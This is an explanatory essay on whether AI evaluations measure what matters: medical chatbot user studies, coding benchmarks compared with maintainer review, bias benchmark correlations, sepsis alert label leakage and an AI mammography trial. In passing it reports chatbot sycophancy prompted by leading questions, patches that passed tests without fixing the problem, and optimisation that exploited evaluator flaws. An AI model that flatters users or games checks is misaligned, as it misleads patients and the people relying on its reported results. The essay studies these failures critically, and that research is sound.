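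The first participant had left out how the headache began, and GPT-4o didn't ask whether the pain had started suddenly. But the biostatistician Lumley (2026) points out in *Medical chatbots* that the stiff neck, which the participant did mention, was also a sign of something very serious. Lumley argues that knowing what to ask a non-specialist is an important part of a doctor's training, so it isn't unfair to expect the same of a chatbot.

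Some failures had little to do with missing symptoms. In two conversations, the model started with a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more detail. In another, it recommended that someone in Britain call an incomplete American phone number and Australia's emergency line. Several participants asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited the useful replies the model could give. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of real health conversations, treats leading questions as a possible trigger for sycophancy.

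Participants also had trouble picking the right answer out of the replies. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of those suggestions were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than choosing from the models' suggestions at random. Treating the chatbot like a person seems to have swayed two participants, one of whom said it "seemed pretty confident".

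A rough calculation shows how much the second loss matters. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but under 34.5% of final answers included one, so people kept a correct suggestion at most half the time. If a better model made a correct suggestion in every conversation and people still kept half, they would name a relevant condition in about 50% of their answers, hardly more than the control group managed without a chatbot.

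The chatbots were answering the right questions, whereas the hospital risk score predicted the wrong thing. But the chatbots' scores covered only the model's share of the work. Getting someone to the right care depends on the person and the model together, so the model's score alone can't show how well the pair will do.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Developers usually test medical knowledge with exam questions, most often from a benchmark called MedQA. Bean and colleagues selected the 236 MedQA questions that mentioned conditions relevant to their scenarios. The models generally scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for humans. But a model's exam score on a topic was largely unrelated to how well its users did on the matching scenario. In several cases, the model scored over 80% on the questions while its users scored under 20% on the scenario.

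The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than it seems because some topics had very few questions. Tinnitus had only six, so a single question moved the score by 17 percentage points, and that much noise can hide a real relationship. The gap between the exam and user scores is harder to attribute to noise, because the exam score was higher than the users' score for naming conditions in all 30 combinations of model and scenario.

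*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) offers an explanation, which it calls the preformulation gap. An exam question presents a case that somebody has already organized. In a consultation, the doctor first has to draw out the main complaint and organize the patient's story so that it can guide the next step. A model can answer every exam question correctly without having to do this.

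The Oxford team also tested the three models with simulated patients, which seem cheaper to use than real participants. They told GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and let it consult each model, for 300 conversations in all. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, well above the rates for real participants. Their results also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right level of care either in all ten attempts or in none.

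The simulation barely showed which scenarios real people would find hard. If it had, it could have been useful despite being too optimistic. Where simulated patients scored ten points higher on level of care, real people scored only two to three points higher. For naming conditions, simulated and real scores were unrelated.

The problem also occurs outside medicine. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start and pushed back less when something went wrong. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compared simulated conversations with about 1,000 real ones and warned that simulation may make chatbots look more capable than they are.

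Developers can make simulated patients less helpful on purpose. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical model whose developers used statistics from 10,965 real health conversations to decide whether a simulated patient's first message should reveal little, some or all of the relevant information. At random points they also instructed the model to ask for what was missing. The simulated patients therefore sometimes leave out information, as real patients do, and the model gets practice in dealing with this. Developers would still need tests with real people to find out whether the simulated patients predict how real people would do.

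### Newer models

All three models in the Oxford study are now old. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that the company had phased out the version of GPT-4o used in the study, and that its current models were much better at health questions and about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. But one of the study's co-authors writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that research on newer versions suggests the same problems remain.

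Newer research on triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care) doesn't settle this. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's consumer health tool, launched in January 2026, on 60 cases written by clinicians. In 52% of the emergencies, the tool recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. But *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reran emergency cases from that test on six other models and found a rate of 17% with the original prompts. The rate rose to 50% when the questions were worded as a patient would word them, the models answered in prose, and advice to be seen that day, or to go to the emergency department if a certain symptom appeared, counted as not urgent enough. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how to score conditional advice.

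*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* is a blinded comparison of three models on questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three underestimated the urgency of some cases. These triage tests show that newer models still make mistakes on their own. None of the tests involved patients, so they didn't measure whether people get more help from newer models than from older ones.

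### Follow-up questions

The best evidence that a better-designed chatbot can recover some of the lost information comes from Google's *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026). The study randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users with symptoms of their own to one of five chatbots, all built on Gemini. One let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. Two worked through the standard questions that medical students learn to ask, and two chose their own questions.

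The researchers checked each chatbot's list of five possible diagnoses against what a clinician had told the user. The four chatbots that interviewed people were about 28% more accurate on average than the one that let the user lead. Those that asked standard questions listed the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 72.1% for those that chose their own questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Users reported the clinicians' diagnoses themselves, and only 1,228 did so, but the higher accuracy of the chatbots that interviewed people fits what the Oxford transcripts suggest about missing symptoms.

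However, Breda and colleagues scored only the chatbot's list, not what the user understood or did next. Their result is relevant to the first loss of information in the Oxford study but not to the second, which was larger. Asking more questions may produce a better list that people still can't use.

Better answers might be harder for patients to use. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five doctors and ten laypeople rated chatbots' replies to patients' questions. The doctors saw clear differences between the models, while the laypeople rated them all about equally well. For ChatGPT, the replies that doctors considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. With so few raters, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that developers can't make replies easier to use just by adding correct information, or identify the hard-to-use ones by asking users whether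 they liked them.

### Real illness

Ethan Goh, who leads a network at Stanford that evaluates medical AI, cautioned in the New York Times story that people may consult a chatbot differently about their own health than about a made-up case. This could change the Oxford results in either direction. Someone in real pain can tell a chatbot where it hurts, even if a written scenario would have left that out, and has more reason to read the reply carefully than a volunteer paid £2.25. But a real patient also has to notice the symptoms, perhaps while frightened, whereas the volunteers were given theirs in writing.

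Studies of real patients have so far measured other things. *More than Decision Support* (2026), a diary study of patients in China, describes a woman who went to hospital for an ear examination as soon as two chatbots stressed that her problem was serious. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports on a trial at one American hospital in which doctors watched every conversation. The doctors never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, but they corrected or supplemented as many as six. The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the chatbot made patients better off.

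A larger trial in China comes closer to repeating the Oxford experiment. According to Veeva's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople Large Language Model Collaboration*, the trial randomly assigned people to use either DeepSeek or a search engine, and it compares their decisions with their own first guesses, with the model alone and with doctors. It finished in July 2025 with 6,360 participants, but its results do not seem to be out yet. The comparison with first guesses would be especially useful because it could show how often people correct a wrong idea after talking with the model and how often they abandon a right one.

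## Checking whether a metric measures the intended function

The medical chatbots' exam scores were poor predictors of how well their users would do. Social scientists face the same problem when they measure abstract things such as democracy or media bias, and they have developed ways to check whether a measure captures what it is meant to capture. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, propose applying these methods to AI evaluation.

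### From an idea to a score

Wallach and colleagues divide measurement into four levels. Suppose a company says its model "can write software a team would accept".

The background concept is everything people might mean by that. A programmer may care mostly that the code works, while a maintainer, who looks after a project and decides which changes to accept, may care just as much that other people can read it.

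The systematised concept is an explicit definition that ties the idea to something observable. Here it could be how often a maintainer of an established open-source project would accept the model's first attempt to fix a reported problem. This definition leaves out companies' private code and later attempts.

The measurement instrument is the procedure that produces the numbers. One candidate is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from real software projects. Epoch AI explains that the model gets a description of the problem and the project's code from before the fix, then writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. The benchmark then runs one set of tests to check that the patch solves the problem and another to check that everything that worked before still works.

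The measurements are the resulting scores, such as 60%.

According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument without writing down the systematised concept. People who read that a model scored 60% may assume it can fix 60% of problems to a team's satisfaction, even though the tests didn't measure whether the code was readable. Writing down the systematised concept also lets people who can't read test code object to it. The paper's main example is a measure of text that demeans social groups. People with disabilities might point out that the definition doesn't cover text that calls them "inspirational".

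### Four kinds of evidence

There is no set of correct answers for "software a team would accept", so the evidence for a benchmark's validity has to be indirect. Wallach and colleagues describe seven kinds of evidence, four of which are especially useful for checking a benchmark.

| Kind of validity | What to check | What it might reveal about a coding benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Whether the test covers the important parts of the concept and nothing else | It ignores readability, or rejects working code over a detail nobody asked for |
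| Convergent | Whether scores agree with other measures of the same concept | It ranks models differently from expert reviewers |
| Discriminant | Whether scores differ from measures of other concepts | It mostly rewards remembering published code |
| Predictive | Whether scores predict related things outside the test | Higher-scoring models don't get more code accepted |

A convergent check would have exposed the hospital risk score, because predicted cost and chronic illness gave different pictures of who was sick.

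Evidence that a metric is valid applies only to a particular use. A benchmark that works well for open-source projects may work poorly for a bank's payment system, so Wallach and colleagues want developers to check validity again whenever they use a measurement instrument in a new setting.

### Passing tests and satisfying maintainers

METR (2026) compared SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests.

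The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had originally accepted, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treated this as the best rate a model could reasonably achieve and divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted got an adjusted rate of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores. Maintainers would have rejected about half the patches that passed. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, and others broke code elsewhere. Some passed without fixing the problem, which was the one thing the tests were supposed to check.

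Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI warns that programmers write tests to check one specific change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works. But this seems to be the smaller problem on SWE-bench Verified. When METR's maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests, they found a valid one for only 1 of 27 problems.

The size of the gap is uncertain because it depends on the 68% figure, which comes from only 47 patches. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR did not include this uncertainty in its results. Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points. The low 68% rate also suggests that maintainers disagree about what is acceptable, so no test could match all of them.

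METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, while a human programmer usually gets comments and revises the patch. METR thinks that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems.

The newest model in METR's comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old. It improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, so later models may have closed some of the gap. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains the program SwiftTerm, estimates that about 80% of the changes people now send him involve AI. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he writes that over the past year these fixes went from plainly wrong or superficial to roughly right. This is one maintainer's impression, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with current models.

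### Predicting how much work gets done

On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive inadvertently created a test of predictive validity by cutting off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 10.8 points lower on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) followed 297 of these users on GitHub, a site where programmers propose changes as "pull requests" and projects "merge" the ones they accept.

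Hua compared the users' merge rates with and without Fable 5, controlling for other changes on the same days with data from 8,908 developers who had never used it. The share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3). Merge rates did not rise after five ordinary model upgrades either.

This evidence doesn't fully support Hua's title, because the merge rate is a weak measure of work. Even before Fable 5 came out, projects had merged about 93% of these users' pull requests within a week, which left little room for improvement. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the person who merged the change was also its author 95% of the time. A merge therefore mostly shows that the developer was satisfied, as Hua acknowledges. Many users also didn't go back to Fable 5 when it returned. Only 27% of their later pull requests named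 it, which would dilute any effect.

The number of merged pull requests per week has no such ceiling. It fell in both groups in the week after an upgrade, but was 2.4% higher for developers who upgraded, relative to those who didn't. The interval runs from −4.9% to 10.2%, so a useful gain is still possible. A count of merges also wouldn't show whether each change took less time.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) did measure time and found a clear difference. Researchers randomly assigned people to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This was a pilot with a single task, which had a numerical score like those in many benchmarks. The result suggests that a better model helps people reach a measurable goal sooner,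 but not that a team would accept the code they end up with.

### What 445 benchmark papers reported

Most benchmarks have had much less scrutiny than SWE-bench Verified. Bean, who also led the Oxford chatbot study, and 28 other experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports how many of these papers followed practices that support construct validity.

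| Practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

Of the definitions the papers gave, 47.8% were of things whose meaning people dispute, such as harmlessness. In total, about 59% of the benchmarks lacked a widely agreed definition of what they measured, either because the paper gave none or because people dispute the meaning.

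The choice of questions was often a problem too. Many researchers used material that was easy to get, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Bean and colleagues give the example of a school mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its organisers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on those questions is weak evidence of how well it handles large numbers.

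The low rate of statistical testing matters when scores are close. On a benchmark with 500 questions, a model that gets 60% right has a margin of error of about four points either way, so a two-point lead over another model could easily be due to chance.

Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers define what they want to measure, test separately for other skills that might affect the score, choose representative questions and examine the models' mistakes. For example, a model might fail a reasoning question only because it put the right answer in the wrong format.

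These counts describe what the papers reported, not whether the benchmarks work. A paper could count as giving evidence if it only argued that its questions resembled real tasks, and a benchmark could be valid even if its developers hadn't shown that it was. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) therefore goes too far when it cites the review and concludes that the lack of evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless". The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without publishing at a conference.

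### What 56 benchmarks measured

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested benchmarks directly instead of reading what their developers wrote. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what each was supposed to measure. Four groups covered capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, and seven covered safety, such as bias and refusing dangerous requests. They dropped eight benchmarks because the models' scores were too similar or the answer format distorted the scores.

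For each pair of the remaining 48, they calculated how similarly the two benchmarks ranked the models. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, the rank correlation (when there are no ties) is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The rank correlation coefficient is 1 when the two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. An invented example with five models shows how this coefficient can expose a mislabelled benchmark.

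| Model | Rank on bias test X | Rank on another bias test | Rank on a reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 2 | 5 |

Test X correlates at −0.3 with the other bias test and at 0.9 with the reasoning test. It seems to measure something closer to reasoning than to what the other bias test measures.

Desai and colleagues found a milder version of this in BBQ, which is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model. The average absolute correlation of BBQ's accuracy score was 0.15 higher with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. One of its questions suggests why. The model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then has to answer which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that picks John may be relying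 on a stereotype, or it may just be bad at recognizing when a passage doesn't contain the answer.

Safety benchmarks with the same label often gave inconsistent results. For bias and refusal, many correlations were close to zero or negative. Capability benchmarks correlated with each other, but the correlations were often as strong between reasoning and knowledge benchmarks as within either group.

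In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared subject did. Benchmarks that used an AI model as the judge tended to agree with one another, regardless of what they were supposed to measure.

Neither pattern proves that the benchmarks are bad. Bias may be several different things, in which case two sound tests of it could rank models differently. Two distinct abilities can also rise together. In a school with pupils aged 5 to 16, children with bigger feet read better, because older children have bigger feet and have learned to read better. Newer and larger models may likewise be better at both reasoning and knowledge. Desai and colleagues did not adjust for a model's general ability, though they suggest a way to do it.

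The method can tell concepts apart when the difference is large. For example, models that did well at refusing dangerous requests tended to do badly on benchmarks that measure over-refusal (turning down harmless requests), as one would expect if some models are simply more cautious.

### Defending the choice of metric

These checks can show that a benchmark doesn't measure a given definition of bias or fairness, but they can't show which definition to use. In *Measuring the right thing*, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025) describe a two-step way to defend that choice.

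Developers first move from a concept to a conception, which is one specific interpretation of the concept. They ask what the concept is for in a given setting and pick the interpretation that best serves that function. They then turn the conception into a metric by identifying what matters under that conception and finding a way to measure it.

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp's main example is a bank that wants its lending algorithm to be fair. One conception of fairness comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst-off people and everyone has a fair chance at the better positions. On this view, the bank should look at whatever most affects the finances of its worst-off applicants. Simulations of lending suggest this is usually a loan they can't repay. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp therefore recommend comparing groups by their false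 positive rates, where a false positive is a loan the bank grants and the borrower fails to repay.

A bank that skipped these steps might choose demographic parity (another name for statistical parity) and lend to the same share of each group. This can hurt the people it is meant to help. Suppose repaying a loan leaves a borrower $1,000 better off and defaulting leaves them $3,000 worse off. To reach parity, the bank lends to 20 more people from a poorer group, each with an even chance of repaying. On average, ten repay and gain $10,000 in total, while the other ten default and lose $30,000. More generally, if a borrower gains *g* by repaying and loses *c* by defaulting, a loan helps on average only when the chance of repayment is above *c*/(*g* + *c*), which is 75% here.

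The recommended metric can also become a bad target. A bank that refused every applicant would have a false positive rate of zero for both groups but would help nobody. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp partly address this by saying that the bank should also keep its predictions accurate and, if necessary, measure the worse-off group's finances directly.

Other settings need other metrics. In medical diagnosis, a missed illness may do the most harm, so false negatives could matter more. In insurance, the choice of metric depends on which risks people think they should share. If everyone should share all risks equally, as in some health insurance, a fair insurer charges everyone the same. If only people with similar risks should share costs, as in most car insurance, an insurer can fairly charge riskier drivers more.

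The two steps don't settle which conception is right. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp admit that their lending example uses Rawls's view because it is influential, not because they have argued that it suits banks. Someone who thinks every group has an equal claim to credit could follow the same steps and arrive at demographic parity. The benefit is that the two sides would then be arguing about the purpose of lending instead of about statistics, so applicants could take part.

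### Costs and objections

Checking validity takes money and time. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours on a single Nvidia H200 chip, or around six weeks of continuous running. They have released their data so that the developer of a new benchmark can compare it with existing ones more cheaply.

Evidence from people at work is harder to get. METR began an experiment in August 2025 to measure how much AI speeds up programmers, but a growing number declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that this probably made AI look less helpful than it is. Such checks may be worth the expense for a system that decides who gets medical care, but not for one that sorts holiday photographs. Wallach and colleagues want stronger evidence for high-stakes uses, though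 they admit there is no definite answer to how much is enough.

Methods designed for people may not suit AI models. A person who passes a medical licensing exam has usually learned to talk to patients too, but a chatbot that passes may not have. Wallach and colleagues warn against simply giving models tests designed for humans, and propose borrowing only the process of checking a test. That process also has to change, because researchers normally check convergent validity by comparing a new test with one they already trust, and AI has few such tests. If every bias benchmark had the same flaw, their results could agree and still be wrong.

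A benchmark can also lose its validity once developers start optimising for it, as happened when searches for faster code found flaws in their evaluators. A check made when the benchmark was launched would not reveal this.

Some people doubt that these checks are necessary. Wallach and colleagues report hearing that current evaluations are flawed but "kind of work", and correlations between capability benchmarks give that view some support. If most benchmarks rank models in a similar order, almost any of them will give a buyer a rough idea of which model is more capable. METR does not argue against using benchmarks to compare models, despite the gap it found.

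A rough ranking is less useful to someone who needs to know whether a model can do a particular job. Models improve fastest on tasks that a computer can check and remain weaker on tasks that require judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Rough rankings are also less useful for safety, where benchmarks with the same label often rank models differently, so a good score on one is weak evidence of how a model will do on the others.

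Branford and Kraft object that better measurement can't fix a problem of incentives. High scores bring companies customers and prestige, so companies have reasons to influence the benchmarks or choose which results to publish. They point to FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that OpenAI used to advertise its o3 model in December 2024. OpenAI had paid Epoch AI to build the benchmark, and the two had agreed to keep their partnership secret until o3's release. None of the validity checks would have revealed that arrangement, so buyers also need to know who paid for a benchmark and who could see its questions.

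## Testing in use, consulting those affected and deciding not to deploy

Even a sound benchmark tests a model without the people who will use it. Before relying on a system, an organisation can also check whether its output arrives in time to help, run a trial that measures the outcome people care about, and ask the people affected whether they want it at all. Sepsis alerts in American hospitals show how much timing alone can change a score.

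### Alerts that came after the doctor had acted

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and about a third of hospital deaths in the United States involve it. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, so hospitals want a warning before the signs are obvious. Hundreds of them installed a model, made by the health-records software company Epic Systems, that recalculates each patient's risk several times an hour.

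Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an area under the ROC curve of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, and doctors had already given most of those with sepsis timely antibiotics. Of the 6,971 stays with an alert, 183 (about 1 in 38) involved a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

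In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap between the two AUROCs to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition wasn't the one that matters to patients. Other hospitals' results were also lower than Epic's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three outside studies and reported an AUROC of 0.65.

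In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested how well the same model performed before treatment began. They used 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a clinician already suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, one of these orders came before the patient met the formal definition. They then scored the model on three sets of predictions.

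| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before that and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last row is roughly what a hospital would get by flagging patients at random, since about 5% of randomly chosen patients would have sepsis too.

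This is partly because the model's inputs include antibiotics. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the order raises the patient's score, and an alert goes off before the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. A standard evaluation counts that alert as an early warning even though the doctor already suspected sepsis, a problem researchers call label leakage.

Leakage is probably only part of the explanation. The model also had less data early on, typically 22 clinical orders per sepsis patient instead of 79. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders, and its AUROC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. The evaluation may also have slightly understated the model's performance, because it used each patient's highest score, and patients who never developed sepsis probably had longer stretches of predictions and so more chances of a high score.

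Even the formal definition of sepsis may date its onset too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition, which developers often use as the training label. A model that predicted this label perfectly an hour ahead would still alert clinicians six hours after the average time they chose.

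Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model in different workflows and published evidence that it helped patients. That is possible, because what staff do with an alert matters as much as the score behind it. But Kamran and colleagues cite one study that found patients with sepsis did not get antibiotics any sooner.

### The newer sepsis model

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, including Michigan's. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for predictions made before patients met the definition of sepsis, and still 0.80 to 0.90 when counting only those made before clinicians showed signs of recognising it. For the cases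 it caught, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the clinicians, depending on the site.

This is a large improvement, and it suggests that the first version's failure was not inherent in predicting sepsis. But the alerts are still often wrong. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. If each alert is counted separately, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed in the next 12 hours.

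The 60% figure also excludes patients who met the sepsis definition in the first hour without a blood count, because the new model is unreliable that early without one. At Michigan these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the rest would mean catching about 42% of all cases. The threshold also varied, from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far too many alerts or miss most cases.

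A model already in use can influence the data used to test it. In this study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompted those orders, it was more likely to be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the switch, which suggests the effect was small. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

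None of these results shows whether fewer patients died. The review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* describes a study that measured deaths using a different alert system, TREWS. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals, adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. But the study did not randomise how quickly clinicians responded, and a ward with time to answer alerts may also give better care in other ways.

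### A randomised trial in breast screening

Random assignment deals with that problem, because the groups should then differ only by chance and by the system under test. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, software sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and highlighted suspicious areas.

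The main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening, either before the next one or within two years. They matter because the screening may have missed them, and because they are often more aggressive. The table adds detection results from an earlier report on the trial, which Sánchez (2026) summarises in *Augmentation or erosion?*.

| Outcome | With AI | Without AI | Statistically significant? |
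|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | Yes (p = 0.0021) |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | No (p = 0.41) |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% | Yes (p = 0.031) |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% | No (p = 0.88) |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.2%. If a mammogram ordinarily takes two readings, those in the AI group averaged about 1.12, so nearly nine in ten were read by only one radiologist.

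The trial's designers set out to show that AI did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly met its goal but did not establish a reduction. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) overstates the result when it reports that AI "reduces" later diagnoses by 12%. The group screened with AI also had fewer interval cancers of aggressive types (43 compared with 59), but the researchers reported this only descriptively, and chance alone would produce a gap that size more than one time in ten.

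Screening with AI found 338 cancers, 76 more than screening without it, in groups of almost equal size. If all 76 would otherwise have been diagnosed within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by about 76. They fell by 11, from 93 to 82. Chance could explain part of the difference, but many of the extra cancers would probably have been diagnosed later than that or never.

Screening could save a life by finding a dangerous cancer years early, but it can also lead to needless treatment by finding a cancer that would never have caused symptoms. Doctors call the second case overdiagnosis. The share of cancers found at screening counts both kinds. Even if interval cancers had stayed at 93, finding 76 more cancers at screening would have raised that share from 73.8% to 78.4%, most of the improvement. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

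So even this trial relied on proxies, but they were much closer to the purpose of screening than the software's accuracy on old images. It compared a whole screening service, including its radiologists, with and without AI. The service with AI found more cancers with far less work and no measurable rise in false alarms, which is a good reason to adopt it in a similar programme. The result may not carry over everywhere, since the trial used one AI system, one type of scanner and fairly experienced radiologists. The researchers also collected no data on race or ethnicity, so they couldn't report results by group.

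Trials can also show that an accurate model doesn't help its users. Sánchez describes one in which doctors worked through written cases. Those using GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The Oxford study of medical chatbots found a similar gap between how well the chatbots did alone and how well members of the public did using them.

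The drawback of such trials is that they take a long time. The Swedish trial enrolled its first participants in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026, and developers can replace a model several times in that time. Trials that measure easier outcomes are quicker but less informative. In one trial of AI-assisted colonoscopy, doctors found adenomas (growths that can become cancer) in 54.8% of patients with AI and 40.4% without it, but the trial didn't measure whether fewer people got cancer. Trials can also miss long-term effects on staff. In a before-and-after study that Sánchez cites, doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had started using it routinely, though other changes over the same period might explain the fall.

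### Bringing in the people affected

Hardly anyone objects to finding sepsis or cancer earlier, so there was little need to debate the aim in these studies. A trial is less useful when people disagree about the aim, because somebody still has to choose which outcome to measure.

*Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues, 2022) argues that audits concentrate on bias that researchers can quantify, and that developers and researchers working alone miss problems that depend on where people use a system. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021), a review of 62 outside audits, partly supports the first point. Of those audits, 21 were about discrimination and 29 about distortion, such as a search engine favouring certain news sources.

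Yurrita and colleagues arrange the values people might want from a system in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as privacy and security, tend to support each other, while opposite ones, such as privacy and explainability, tend to conflict because explaining a decision can reveal the data behind it. They give each value specific criteria, and each criterion something people can check, such as an error rate, a procedure or a visible cue in the software. They also match explanations to audiences, so that a customer doesn't have to read documents meant for engineers. Their worked example is an application for life insurance.

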